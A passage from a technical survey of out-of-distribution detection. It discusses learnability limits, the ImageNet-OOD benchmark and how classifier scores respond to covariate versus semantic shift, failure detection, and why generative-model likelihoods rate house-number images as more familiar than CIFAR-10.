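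For expected loss, the best decision on an input that could be either ID or OOD depends on how common OOD inputs will be, and ID examples contain no information about that. Accepting every input avoids all mistakes on ID inputs, and rejecting every input avoids all mistakes on OOD inputs, but no detector can do both where the two overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable without overlap, even when the detectors' complexity is limited enough that supervised learning would normally be possible. They also find conditions under which detection is learnable, such as a finite set of possible inputs with a rich enough family of detectors, but conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

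How much this result matters depends on what one assumes about the data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) first strengthens it by showing that no algorithm succeeds in every case, even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap and the number of examples needed may differ from one distribution to the next. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the test inputs is OOD, then for any algorithm there are cases in which its expected error rate is at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, minus an arbitrarily small amount. With $\alpha = 0.1$ that is 9%, hardly better than the 10% from accepting every input. This happens because infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions fit any finite sample, and a detector that guards against all of them has to reject most ordinary inputs.

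OOD detection becomes possible under modest assumptions. Suppose every OOD input lies at least some known distance from every possible ID input. Then the algorithm can draw a ball of that radius around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. It never accepts an OOD input, and the balls cover more of the ID inputs as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for densities that vary smoothly, and for ID distributions that have a density and occupy a convex region. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have such properties.

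These positive results are about detecting a shift. Identifying which kind of shift occurred is harder, and the assumptions above are not enough to do it. In the Gaussian example, imagine a second world in which blur moves the trucks to (0, 4) and the deer lie at (4, 0). The training data are the same in both worlds, so any detector learned from them is also the same, but the correct answer for each flagged picture is reversed. A rule that is right 99.8% of the time in one world is right 0.2% of the time in the other, and every rule averages exactly 50% over the two, however many statistics it uses. Knowing that blur raises the first number and not the second requires other information, such as examples of blurred pictures or an engineer's understanding of what blur does to an image.

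Franc and colleagues also prove that their problem of accepting and refusing inputs is not learnable from ID data alone, and they propose collecting more data. Their method records unlabelled inputs from the deployed system, which are a mixture of ID and OOD, and trains a model to estimate the ratio $g(x)$ by comparing them with the training set. This provides information about the shifts that occur. Applied to the trucks and deer, however, the method would estimate the merged ratio, which is the same for a blurred truck at (4, 0) as for a deer at (0, 4). Someone who plotted the recorded inputs would see two separate clusters outside the training data, but would still have to look at a few of the images to find out which cluster contained the blurred trucks.

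## ImageNet-OOD: how classifier-based scores respond to appearance and to new classes

In the Gaussian example, distance from the training data could not separate blurred trucks from deer. Most benchmarks cannot show whether existing scores have the same problem with real photographs. A typical benchmark takes its known classes from one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and its new classes from another, such as photographs of house numbers. The house numbers belong to new classes, but they also differ from CIFAR-10 in framing, colour and background, so when a detector flags them, we can't tell which difference it responded to.

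### A test set that changes the class and little else

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD in 2023 to separate changes in appearance from new classes. Its known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, the standard photograph collection for training image classifiers. Earlier benchmarks for these classifiers had faults. Some took their new classes from a single domain, such as textures or scenes. Others covered many domains but collected their photographs by a different procedure from ImageNet-1K. Some included known classes by mistake. For example, ImageNet-O counts "pastry dough" as new, although ImageNet-1K already has a class called "dough".

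Yang and colleagues took their new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. The same procedure produced both, so the photographs should look alike apart from what they show. The classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. The team removed the 1,000 known classes and everything above or below them in the tree, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream". They also removed every living thing, because the tree misses relations such as the one between "herbivore" and "cattle". To exclude classes like the cat in the earlier example, which a classifier of dogs and vehicles might reasonably treat as an animal, they widened each known class as far as the tree allowed without merging it with another known class, and removed any new class that fell inside it.

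That left 5,074 candidates, some of which looked the same as a known class. For example, nearly every picture of an "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. Checking every candidate against every known class would have required more than five million comparisons, so the team compared only the 13,831 pairs of classes that share a parent in the tree. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and six hours reviewing images, and ended up with 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

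ImageNet-1K contains hundreds of kinds of animal, but ImageNet-OOD excludes all living things, so it cannot test how a detector responds to an unknown animal, such as the deer.

### New classes against sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs

Yang and colleagues tested changes in appearance with three existing sets of altered pictures of known classes. ImageNet-C contains photographs with digital corruptions at several strengths. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as cartoons, origami and tattoos. ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes.

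The experiments covered nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Four are the scores defined earlier. Max-Logit uses the largest logit, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between the feature vector and each class's weights. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. ReAct and ASH-B alter the activations before computing the energy. The table gives the AUROC for new-class images against four kinds of known-class images, averaged over the 13 networks.

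| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.807 | 0.554 | 0.363 | 0.380 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.795 | 0.515 | 0.462 | 0.418 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
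| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

When the known classes are shown in ordinary photographs, no detector beats MSP, the oldest, by more than 0.009 AUROC. When they are shown in sketches and renditions, every detector's AUROC falls below 0.5, which means that it usually scores a sketch of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of a new class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and more so than MSP.

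An AUROC well below 0.5 still helps reveal the kind of shift. The nearest-neighbour score is higher for the sketch in 74% of pairs, so someone who knew that sketches and new classes were the only possible shifts could label the highest scores "sketch" and do better than chance. MSP has the highest AUROC for detecting new classes among sketches, but at 0.464 its score contains little information about which of the two an image is. The rule that works for sketches fails for corruptions, where most AUROCs are close to 0.5. ImageNet-C mixes several strengths of corruption, and in the Gaussian example a mixture of mild and severe blur also averaged out to about 0.5.

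One objection is that cartoons and tattoos may simply be further from ordinary photographs than the new classes are. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on a different dataset. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping images at similar distances. For each subset, they computed a detector's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet-1K images. They then fitted a line relating AUROC to distance for each dataset.

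More distant subsets were easier to detect, as expected. But at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected renditions more easily than new classes. For energy, the fitted line's intercept, which is the predicted AUROC at distance zero, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.850 to 0.874 for renditions and 0.755 to 0.779 for new classes. For MSP, the two intervals overlapped. Few images probably lie at distance zero, so the intercept is a weak summary if the slopes differ. The fitted lines are better evidence, because for both energy and ViM the confidence bands for renditions and new classes do not overlap within the plotted range. The comparison still depends on a single network's measure of visual distance.

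A photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. The classifier recognised it with almost 100% confidence, and all four scores ranked it as less unusual than 99% of the new-class images. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the prediction stayed the same and the confidence fell only to 98%, so MSP still ranked the picture as less unusual than 95.3% of the new-class images. The figure dropped to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct.

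Some of this sensitivity exists before a network has learned anything. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so they argued that a sound detector should score at chance on everything. The detectors did score at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored heavily blurred photographs as more unusual than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and renditions as less unusual. This is good evidence that the new-class images and ordinary ones have similar low-level statistics, and that blur and noise affect the scores directly through the pixels. It doesn't explain the results for trained networks, though. Detectors score renditions as less unusual than photographs on an untrained network and more unusual on a trained one, so training must cause that part of the effect.

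### What each family of scores measures

Li and colleagues' argument that these scores measure the wrong thing helps explain such results. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, but it need not learn features that separate both from everything else. If an airplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the network may confidently call it a cat.

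Logit-based scores respond to a classifier's uncertainty between its known classes, and both blur and new classes can cause that uncertainty. Suppose a classifier of cars, trucks and buses produces these made-up logits, in that order: (2, 9, 3) for a sharp truck, (2, 5, 3) for a badly blurred truck and (3, 5, 2) for a deer. The sharp truck has a top probability of 0.997 and an energy of −9.0. The blurred truck and the deer both have a top probability of 0.844 and an energy of −5.17, although blur weakened correct evidence for the truck class and the deer produced weak, incorrect evidence for it. MSP, Max-Logit and energy cannot distinguish the blurred truck from the deer because they depend only on the sizes of the logits.

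Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the softmax probabilities. A change in a familiar object's appearance can lower all the logits together, which may be why energy responded more strongly than MSP to the zoomed ostrich.

Logit scores can also miss new classes. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks and showed it dogs, it classified them as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet-1K were about as confident on pictures of striped textures, a new class, as on ordinary photographs. Known classes can also be flagged as new, because ordinary photographs that contain several known objects produce high uncertainty.

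Feature scores measure distance along the directions the classifier has learned. A sketch lacks the colour and texture of a photograph, so its features can differ along many of these directions, while those of a new object may land close to a known class. To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD images, which no real detector could do in advance. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a curved boundary might separate images that a flat one cannot.

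A larger part of the Mahalanobis score's error came from irrelevant directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the principal components that worked best for a given OOD dataset, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best components differed between datasets, so they could not have chosen them from ID data alone. For one network, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

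Lee and Kang (2026) measured the same limit in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They fitted a linear detector to the features using examples from an OOD dataset, then tested it on other images from that dataset. Its AUROC across 11 ImageNet networks was 0.989. When they fitted it on the other OOD datasets and tested it on a held-out one, the AUROC was 0.917, compared with 0.891 for a score that used no OOD examples. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of the score that used no OOD examples. Most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset. This is the old benchmark problem, because a detector can recognise a dataset by its style as well as by its classes.

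ReAct and ASH-B change the scale of the network's response. ReAct caps each activation before computing the logits. Suppose a logit is the sum of four activations and the cap is 3. The activations (2, 2, 2, 2) and (8, 0, 0, 0) both give a logit of 8 without the cap, but the cap reduces the second logit to 3. ReAct therefore makes an input look more unusual if its response comes from a few very large activations. An unfamiliar object can produce this pattern, and a familiar object drawn in heavy black lines presumably can too. The cap lowers both responses in the same way.

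Individual detectors have narrower biases, which can raise their results on benchmarks whose images come from a different source. On OpenImage-O, one such benchmark, ViM beat MSP by 0.043 and ASH-B beat it by 0.055. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's advantage disappeared and ASH-B did slightly worse than MSP. Among the images on which each detector disagreed most with MSP, Yang and colleagues found that ViM tended to flag pictures resembling textures and ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text.

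Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies. Adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to MSP helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. This is evidence against using the sum as a detector, but they did not test whether the two separate scores could identify the kind of shift. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. They also tried adding an "anything else" class. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice.

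Performance improves slowly as networks get larger. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pre-trained on internet-scale data, still left more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD even with the oracle. Their experiments support the claim that classifiers are not guaranteed to detect new classes, but they do not show that the resulting detectors are useless, since an AUROC of 0.8 is well above chance. In one of their examples, a language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With a threshold set to pass 95% of ID examples, it also passed about 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift. If the model still judges these sentences correctly, passing them may be what its users want rather than a failure.

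### Detecting failures instead of new classes

A detector meant to catch a classifier's mistakes may not need to separate the kinds of shift. Averly and Chao argue for this goal, called failure detection, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Under it, a detector should flag a shifted picture of a known class only if the classifier gets it wrong.

Averly and Chao's evidence comes partly from comparing two ResNet-50 classifiers on renditions. The first, trained in the standard way, classified 36.2% of them correctly, and the second, which used CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, classified 60.6% correctly. Treating all renditions alike would therefore either discard these correct answers or let through the mistakes. With thresholds set to pass 95% of ordinary photographs, MSP flagged 28.4% of renditions for the first classifier and 7.7% for the second. A benchmark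 that counts every rendition as OOD would score the second result as worse, although the second classifier is more accurate. Averly and Chao's approach removes this anomaly, but MSP is still far from solving the problem they set, because it flagged only 7.7% of renditions for the CLIP classifier, which got 39.4% wrong.

Of the five scores they tested, MSP was generally the best at catching mistakes on known classes, whether the images were ordinary or shifted. No score was consistently best at detecting new classes. Yang and colleagues found the same advantage for MSP. On a mixture of corrupted photographs and new classes, its AUROC was 0.555 for detecting new classes and 0.808 for detecting failures. The images and scores are the same in both cases, but flagging a misclassified corrupted photograph counts as correct only in failure detection.

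The choice of goal can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. On ordinary photographs and new classes, Max-Logit beats MSP slightly at detecting new classes but loses to it at detecting failures. Yang and colleagues explained this by splitting the AUROC. If a classifier gets a fraction $a$ of ordinary photographs right, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}},$$

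where the two terms compare new classes with the photographs it gets right and with those it gets wrong. For MSP the two values are 0.869 and 0.547, and for Max-Logit they are 0.863 and 0.618. With $a = 0.78$, the totals are 0.798 and 0.809. Max-Logit gains only because it scores the classifier's mistakes as less unusual, and anyone who wants to catch mistakes would want the opposite. *One Model, Many Behaviors* makes the same split in its 2026 comparison of 56 differently trained ResNet-50 networks.

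Averly and Chao's goal seems right for deciding whether to trust a prediction, but it does not help with finding new classes. Even a perfect failure detector would reject a misclassified blurred truck and a deer in the same way, and the operator would still have to find out which one needs a new class.

Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of new-class images, then measured what share of correctly classified images it also rejected. MSP rejected 18.0% of correctly classified ordinary photographs and 53.6% of correctly classified corrupted ones. The figures were 19.3% and 67.4% for energy, 22.2% and 85.3% for ViM, and 57.8% and 92.3% for nearest neighbours.

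Suppose a camera with a dirty lens produces 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are corrupted but correctly classified and 100 show new classes. At these rates, MSP sends about 557 pictures to the review queue, and 75 of them, or 13%, show new classes. The nearest-neighbour score sends about 906, of which 8% show new classes. Picking pictures at random would give 10%. A failure detector should also pass the 900 correctly classified pictures, so the long queue is a fault by that standard too. If the corruption became severe enough to cause mistakes, a failure detector would be right to reject the corrupted pictures, but the queue would be no better for finding new classes.

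*TASTE* (2026) also judges shifts by their effect on the classifier's task, distinguishing benign shifts from harmful ones. In its tests, detection varied widely across datasets, types of corruption and kinds of shift. A harmful shift can be a corruption or a new class, so this distinction helps determine whether to intervene but not which repair to make.

### What has changed since 2023

Yang and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, and both networks and detectors have improved since. Many researchers still want one detector to flag both kinds of shift. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, presents a method meant to detect both new classes and corrupted or redrawn versions of known ones, and evaluates it on both. Recent tests also confirm that larger covariate shifts are easier to detect. *From Local Geometry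 to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.59 for most detectors on two sets close to ImageNet, and better results on larger shifts. A weak alert may therefore come from a mild change in appearance or from a new class that resembles a known one.

Detectors have become considerably better at detecting new classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks. The detectors included Mahalanobis++, a 2025 version of the Mahalanobis score that scales feature vectors to length one. On ImageNet-OOD, the best detector for a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.856, and the best for EVA02-L, a large transformer, reached 0.962. The best average in 2023 was 0.807.

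Part of this improvement may come from leakage, because five of the eight networks, including EVA02-L, were trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied ImageNet-OOD's new classes. Li and colleagues had warned about such networks after seeing detection improve sharply while classification accuracy barely changed. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K, so its result is a fairer comparison, although choosing the best of 21 detectors after the test inflates that result too.

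Rozumnyi and colleagues also question whether ImageNet-OOD fully removes differences in appearance, since its images did not go through the selection process for ImageNet-1K. Their own set consists of 655 images from the ImageNet-1K validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. On these images, the highest AUROC for any of the eight networks was 0.842. With thresholds set to accept 95% of known-class images as known, every combination of network and detector also accepted at least 64% of the new-class images. These results do not prove that differences in appearance caused the higher results on ImageNet-OOD, because people had mistaken the 655 images for known classes, and more than half show close relatives of those classes, such as another breed or a related species.

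*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) used a large CLIP model to test whether the newer detectors still confuse new classes with altered pictures of known ones, which neither result above shows. One of its scores, MCM, applies the MSP formula to the similarities between an image and the names of the known classes. Its AUROC for separating ImageNet-OOD images from sketches was 0.858, from renditions 0.788 and from corrupted photographs 0.708. The corresponding averages for MSP in 2023 were 0.464, 0.480 and 0.555. The formula is the same, so the improvement must come mainly from the model and its training. A model trained on captioned images of many styles can match a sketch of a truck to the word "truck", whereas a network trained only on photographs may never have seen a sketch.

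ClusterMine, the new method in the same paper, also compares each image with tens of thousands of other words from WordNet. This raised the three figures to 0.884, 0.859 and 0.838. With a suitable model, a single score can therefore separate new classes from redrawn or corrupted known ones fairly well, so the below-chance results of 2023 do not apply to single scores in general. The separation improves because the altered images score closer to ordinary photographs, which means an operator using the score to find new classes will get fewer alerts about a camera that has worked loose.

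## Generative-model likelihoods in images and text

The scores tested on ImageNet-OOD all depend on a classifier trained to tell classes apart. The negative log-likelihood, $-\log p_\theta(x)$, instead comes from a generative model with parameters $\theta$, which is trained without labels to estimate the training distribution's density at each input $x$.

Likelihood under a generative model long seemed the principled score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed it in 1994. Where the training density is low, a classifier has seen few examples, so its predictions deserve little trust. A density must also integrate to one, so training that raises it on images of trucks should leave less probability for images of deer.

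Normalizing flows made the idea practical, because they compute the likelihood exactly. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a vector of the same size, whose entries should look like independent Gaussian noise. Its log-likelihood is

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|,$$

where $p_Z$ is the density of the noise and the last term, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension: the negative log-likelihood in base 2, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower means more likely. A model that treated all 256 levels of every colour value as equally likely would need 8 bits.

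### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one Glow model, a type of flow, on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They computed likelihoods for images that neither model had seen.

| Training set | Images evaluated | Bits per dimension |
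|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | A uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test pictures | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.833 |

The model encodes the house numbers in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than new pictures from its own training distribution. That is about 3,300 bits over 3,072 pixel values, so the model gives a typical house number a density around $2^{3300}$ times higher. The whole histogram of house-number scores is shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few outliers do not explain the gap. The gap persisted throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it.

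They found the same ordering with two other kinds of generative model. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, also found it in a diffusion model, using the likelihood of a single denoising step. The effect does not occur in the opposite direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood than house numbers, as it should.

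The likelihood score performs much worse than chance when a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on house numbers. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) measured an AUROC of 0.063 for this pair in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*. Reversing the rule would give 0.937, but the reversed detector would rate random pixels as the most ordinary images.

### Pixel statistics

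Nalisnick and colleagues traced the ordering to the spread of the pixel values. Suppose the training distribution $P$ and a foreign distribution $Q$ have the same mean image. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around that mean gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb E_P[\log p_\theta] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\big( H\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P) \big),$$

where $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are the covariances and $H$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the mean. If the log-likelihood falls off in every direction, $H$ is negative, and a distribution with less variance than the training data gets a higher average likelihood. For a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the measured variances of the three colour channels turn the right-hand side into

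$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian noise and the $\alpha$ values depend on the trained weights. Since every term is a square, the house numbers come out ahead for practically any weights. The approximation is crude, because it ignores correlations between pixels, but it makes a prediction that anyone can check: pulling all pixel values toward mid-grey should raise the likelihood. It did, for both datasets.

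The correlations that this argument leaves out are central to the account by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. A flow like Glow consists of many coupling layers. Each layer splits the image into two parts and uses one part, $x_{\text{id}}$, to transform the other:

$$x_{\text{change}} \leftarrow \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \odot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}.$$

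The entries of $s$ add up to the layer's volume term, so large values raise the likelihood. But they also magnify whatever remains after the layer adds $t$, and a large remainder lowers the Gaussian term. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood overall only where $-t$ predicts the changed pixels accurately. In an idealised layer, halving the prediction error adds one bit per pixel value, which is about the size of the likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

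Pixels are easiest to predict from their neighbours, which they resemble in nearly all photographs and most closely in smooth ones. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the layers of a flow trained only on images of clothing also predict the pixels of handwritten digits well.

When they added a narrow layer to the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, so that the networks could no longer copy local detail, the clothing model gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change only narrowed the gap for a model of celebrity faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. They also trained flows on the features of an image classifier instead of pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC for house numbers rose to 0.73, but this method again depends on a classifier, here one trained on ImageNet.

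### The typical set of a high-dimensional Gaussian

Both accounts describe what the models do, but neither establishes whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would rank images of house numbers the same way. One group of researchers thinks it could, because in high-dimensional spaces the points with the highest likelihood are not where the data lie.

A Gaussian with $D = 3072$ independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1 has its highest density at the origin. A random draw's squared distance from the origin has mean 3072 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D} \approx 78$, so nearly every draw lies between 53 and 58 units away. The log-density is about 1,536 higher at the origin than at such a draw, yet no sample of practical size would contain a point near the origin. The shell where nearly all draws fall is roughly the typical set, meaning the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to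 its average. On this view, images of house numbers resemble the origin because they lie in a region with high density but hardly any total probability.

The remedy is to flag an input whose likelihood is too high as well as one whose likelihood is too low. As Dauncey and colleagues define it, the typicality score is

$$o_{\text{typ}}(x) = \big|\, {-\log p_\theta(x)} - \hat H \,\big|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of held-out training data. For the Gaussian this equals $\tfrac12 \big| \lVert x \rVert^2 - D \big|$.

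Typicality corrects much of the failure. In tests by Bergamin and colleagues, it raised the AUROC for house numbers under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.063 to 0.862. But the absolute value discards the direction of the deviation. Suppose one fault multiplies every coordinate of a Gaussian draw by 0.9, a crude model of lost contrast, and another adds independent noise of variance 0.19. The squared distance becomes about 2,488 with the first fault and 3,656 with the second. The plain log-likelihood would distinguish the two faults, because the negative log-likelihood is 292 below average for the faded input and 292 above it for the noisy one. The typicality score is 292 for both, more than seven standard deviations from the average.

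Typicality also fails when a foreign dataset's likelihoods are close to the in-distribution average. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Dauncey and colleagues report that typicality has an AUROC of 0.368 on celebrity faces, so the faces tend to lie closer to the average likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images. Typicality also performs at chance on any shift that leaves the distribution of log-likelihoods unchanged, like those in the impossibility theorem.

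### Small errors in the estimated density

Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that images of house numbers lie in a high-density region of CIFAR-10's true distribution. If the two distributions overlapped, no detector could separate them perfectly, and a badly fitted model could beat a perfect one. It seems more natural to assume that the process behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. In that case, the true density of house numbers under CIFAR-10 is zero, and the models' density estimates are wrong.

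They also think the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin has a 75% chance of heads, the most probable long sequence of flips is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one of those with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so size and probability alone give no reason to call all heads an outlier. That seems right. All heads looks suspicious because a stuck coin-flipping machine would produce it often, but the distribution of flips under normal operation contains no information about possible faults.

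A small error in a model can make foreign inputs score as more familiar than training inputs. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million possible training inputs, all equally likely, and 10,000 foreign ones. If the model assigns 1% of the total probability to the foreign inputs, spread evenly, each has probability $10^{-6}$, against $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ for each training input, so every foreign input scores as more familiar. The model still generates training inputs 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 foreign inputs, assigning them 0.01% is enough.

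The gap in the house-number experiment is much larger than in this example, but high-dimensional images also allow a much larger difference in volume. If each of 3,072 pixel values could vary over only half the range in a smooth picture that it could in a detailed one, the smooth pictures would occupy only $2^{-3072}$ of the volume that the detailed ones do. A model could then give the smooth pictures a tiny share of its probability and still give each one an enormous density. Dauncey and colleagues made a similar calculation for the handwritten digits, which all fit into a set of simple images that occupies $10^{-116}$ of the whole image space.

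Zhang and colleagues also point out that density depends on how a file encodes colour. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 pictures from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value changed their likelihoods by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. That range is wider than the likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, so a change of encoding could reverse the ranking of two pictures even under a perfect model. They do not regard this as a defence of the models, because a change of encoding could not give a positive density to an input whose true density is zero.

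Estimation error is the more convincing explanation if the datasets do not overlap, which nobody can test. It is compatible with the findings on pixels, which show that the errors favor smooth images with little variance.

### Noise on one side, blur and house numbers on the other

A preference for smooth images also affects how generative models handle corrupted images. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) tests several generative models, trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, on 19 corruptions at five strengths. The paper's own model, CovariateFlow, splits each picture into a smooth version and the remaining fine detail, then estimates the likelihood of the detail given the smooth version.

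The table gives its AUROCs against clean CIFAR-10 pictures for three scores. The gradient score uses the size of the log-likelihood's gradient with respect to the pixels. Viviers and colleagues call this score typicality, but it differs from the one defined above. The combined score adds the distances of the log-likelihood and the gradient from their training averages, each measured in standard deviations.

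| Shifted images | Negative log-likelihood | Gradient | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, weakest | 1.000 | 0.070 | 0.995 |
| Noise, strongest | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| Blur, weakest | 0.421 | 0.561 | 0.501 |
| Blur, strongest | 0.044 | 0.895 | 0.894 |
| Low contrast, weakest | 0.312 | 0.633 | 0.553 |
| Low contrast, strongest | 0.005 | 0.911 | 0.959 |
| House numbers | 0.003 | 0.899 | 0.900 |

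Noise, blur and low contrast are all corruptions, but they don't all move the log-likelihood in the same direction. Images of house numbers, which belong to new classes, move it the same way as blur. An image with very little contrast scores as more familiar than a clean one in 99.5% of pairs. A detector that flags images that score as unfamiliar would therefore pass a picture of a truck blurred by a loose camera, and the operator would not learn of the fault.

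Some new classes fall on the side of noise rather than blur. A model trained on house numbers, for example, assigns low likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures. The score mostly orders images from smooth to detailed, and both covariate and semantic shifts can move an image either way along that scale.

Even a single type of corruption can make pictures score as more likely than clean ones when it is weak and less likely when it is strong. When Viviers and colleagues trained CovariateFlow on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the AUROC of its negative log-likelihood for noisy pictures was 0.293 at the weakest setting and 0.995 at the strongest. Averages over many corruptions hide these differences. Glow's average AUROC was 0.577 on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.362 on the corrupted ImageNet ones, partly because the ImageNet set contains fewer kinds of noise.

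The combined score detects shifts better than the log-likelihood, with an average AUROC of 0.749 over all CIFAR-10 corruptions, compared with 0.583. But it puts all four strong shifts in the table on the same side of the in-distribution data. The log-likelihood separates strong noise from very low contrast almost perfectly when its direction is kept, but the combined score loses this distinction because it sums absolute distances.

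Keeping the two original statistics separate would preserve the distinction, but it might not help much with new classes. The house-number images have nearly the same AUROCs as the most strongly blurred images on both statistics. Those AUROCs only compare each group with clean images, so the two statistics together might still separate the groups. Viviers and colleagues did not check for this.

### Combining typicality with a test on the parameters

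Bergamin and colleagues paired typicality with a different gradient, taken with respect to the model's parameters. At the end of training, the gradients from ordinary inputs roughly cancel. An input that would pull the parameters strongly in some direction is suspicious. Rao's score test, a classical method from 1948, measures that pull by

$$S(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)^\top \, I(\theta)^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x),$$

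where $I(\theta)$, the Fisher information matrix, rescales the gradient by its usual size. For a large network this matrix is too big to invert, so they kept only an approximation of its diagonal.

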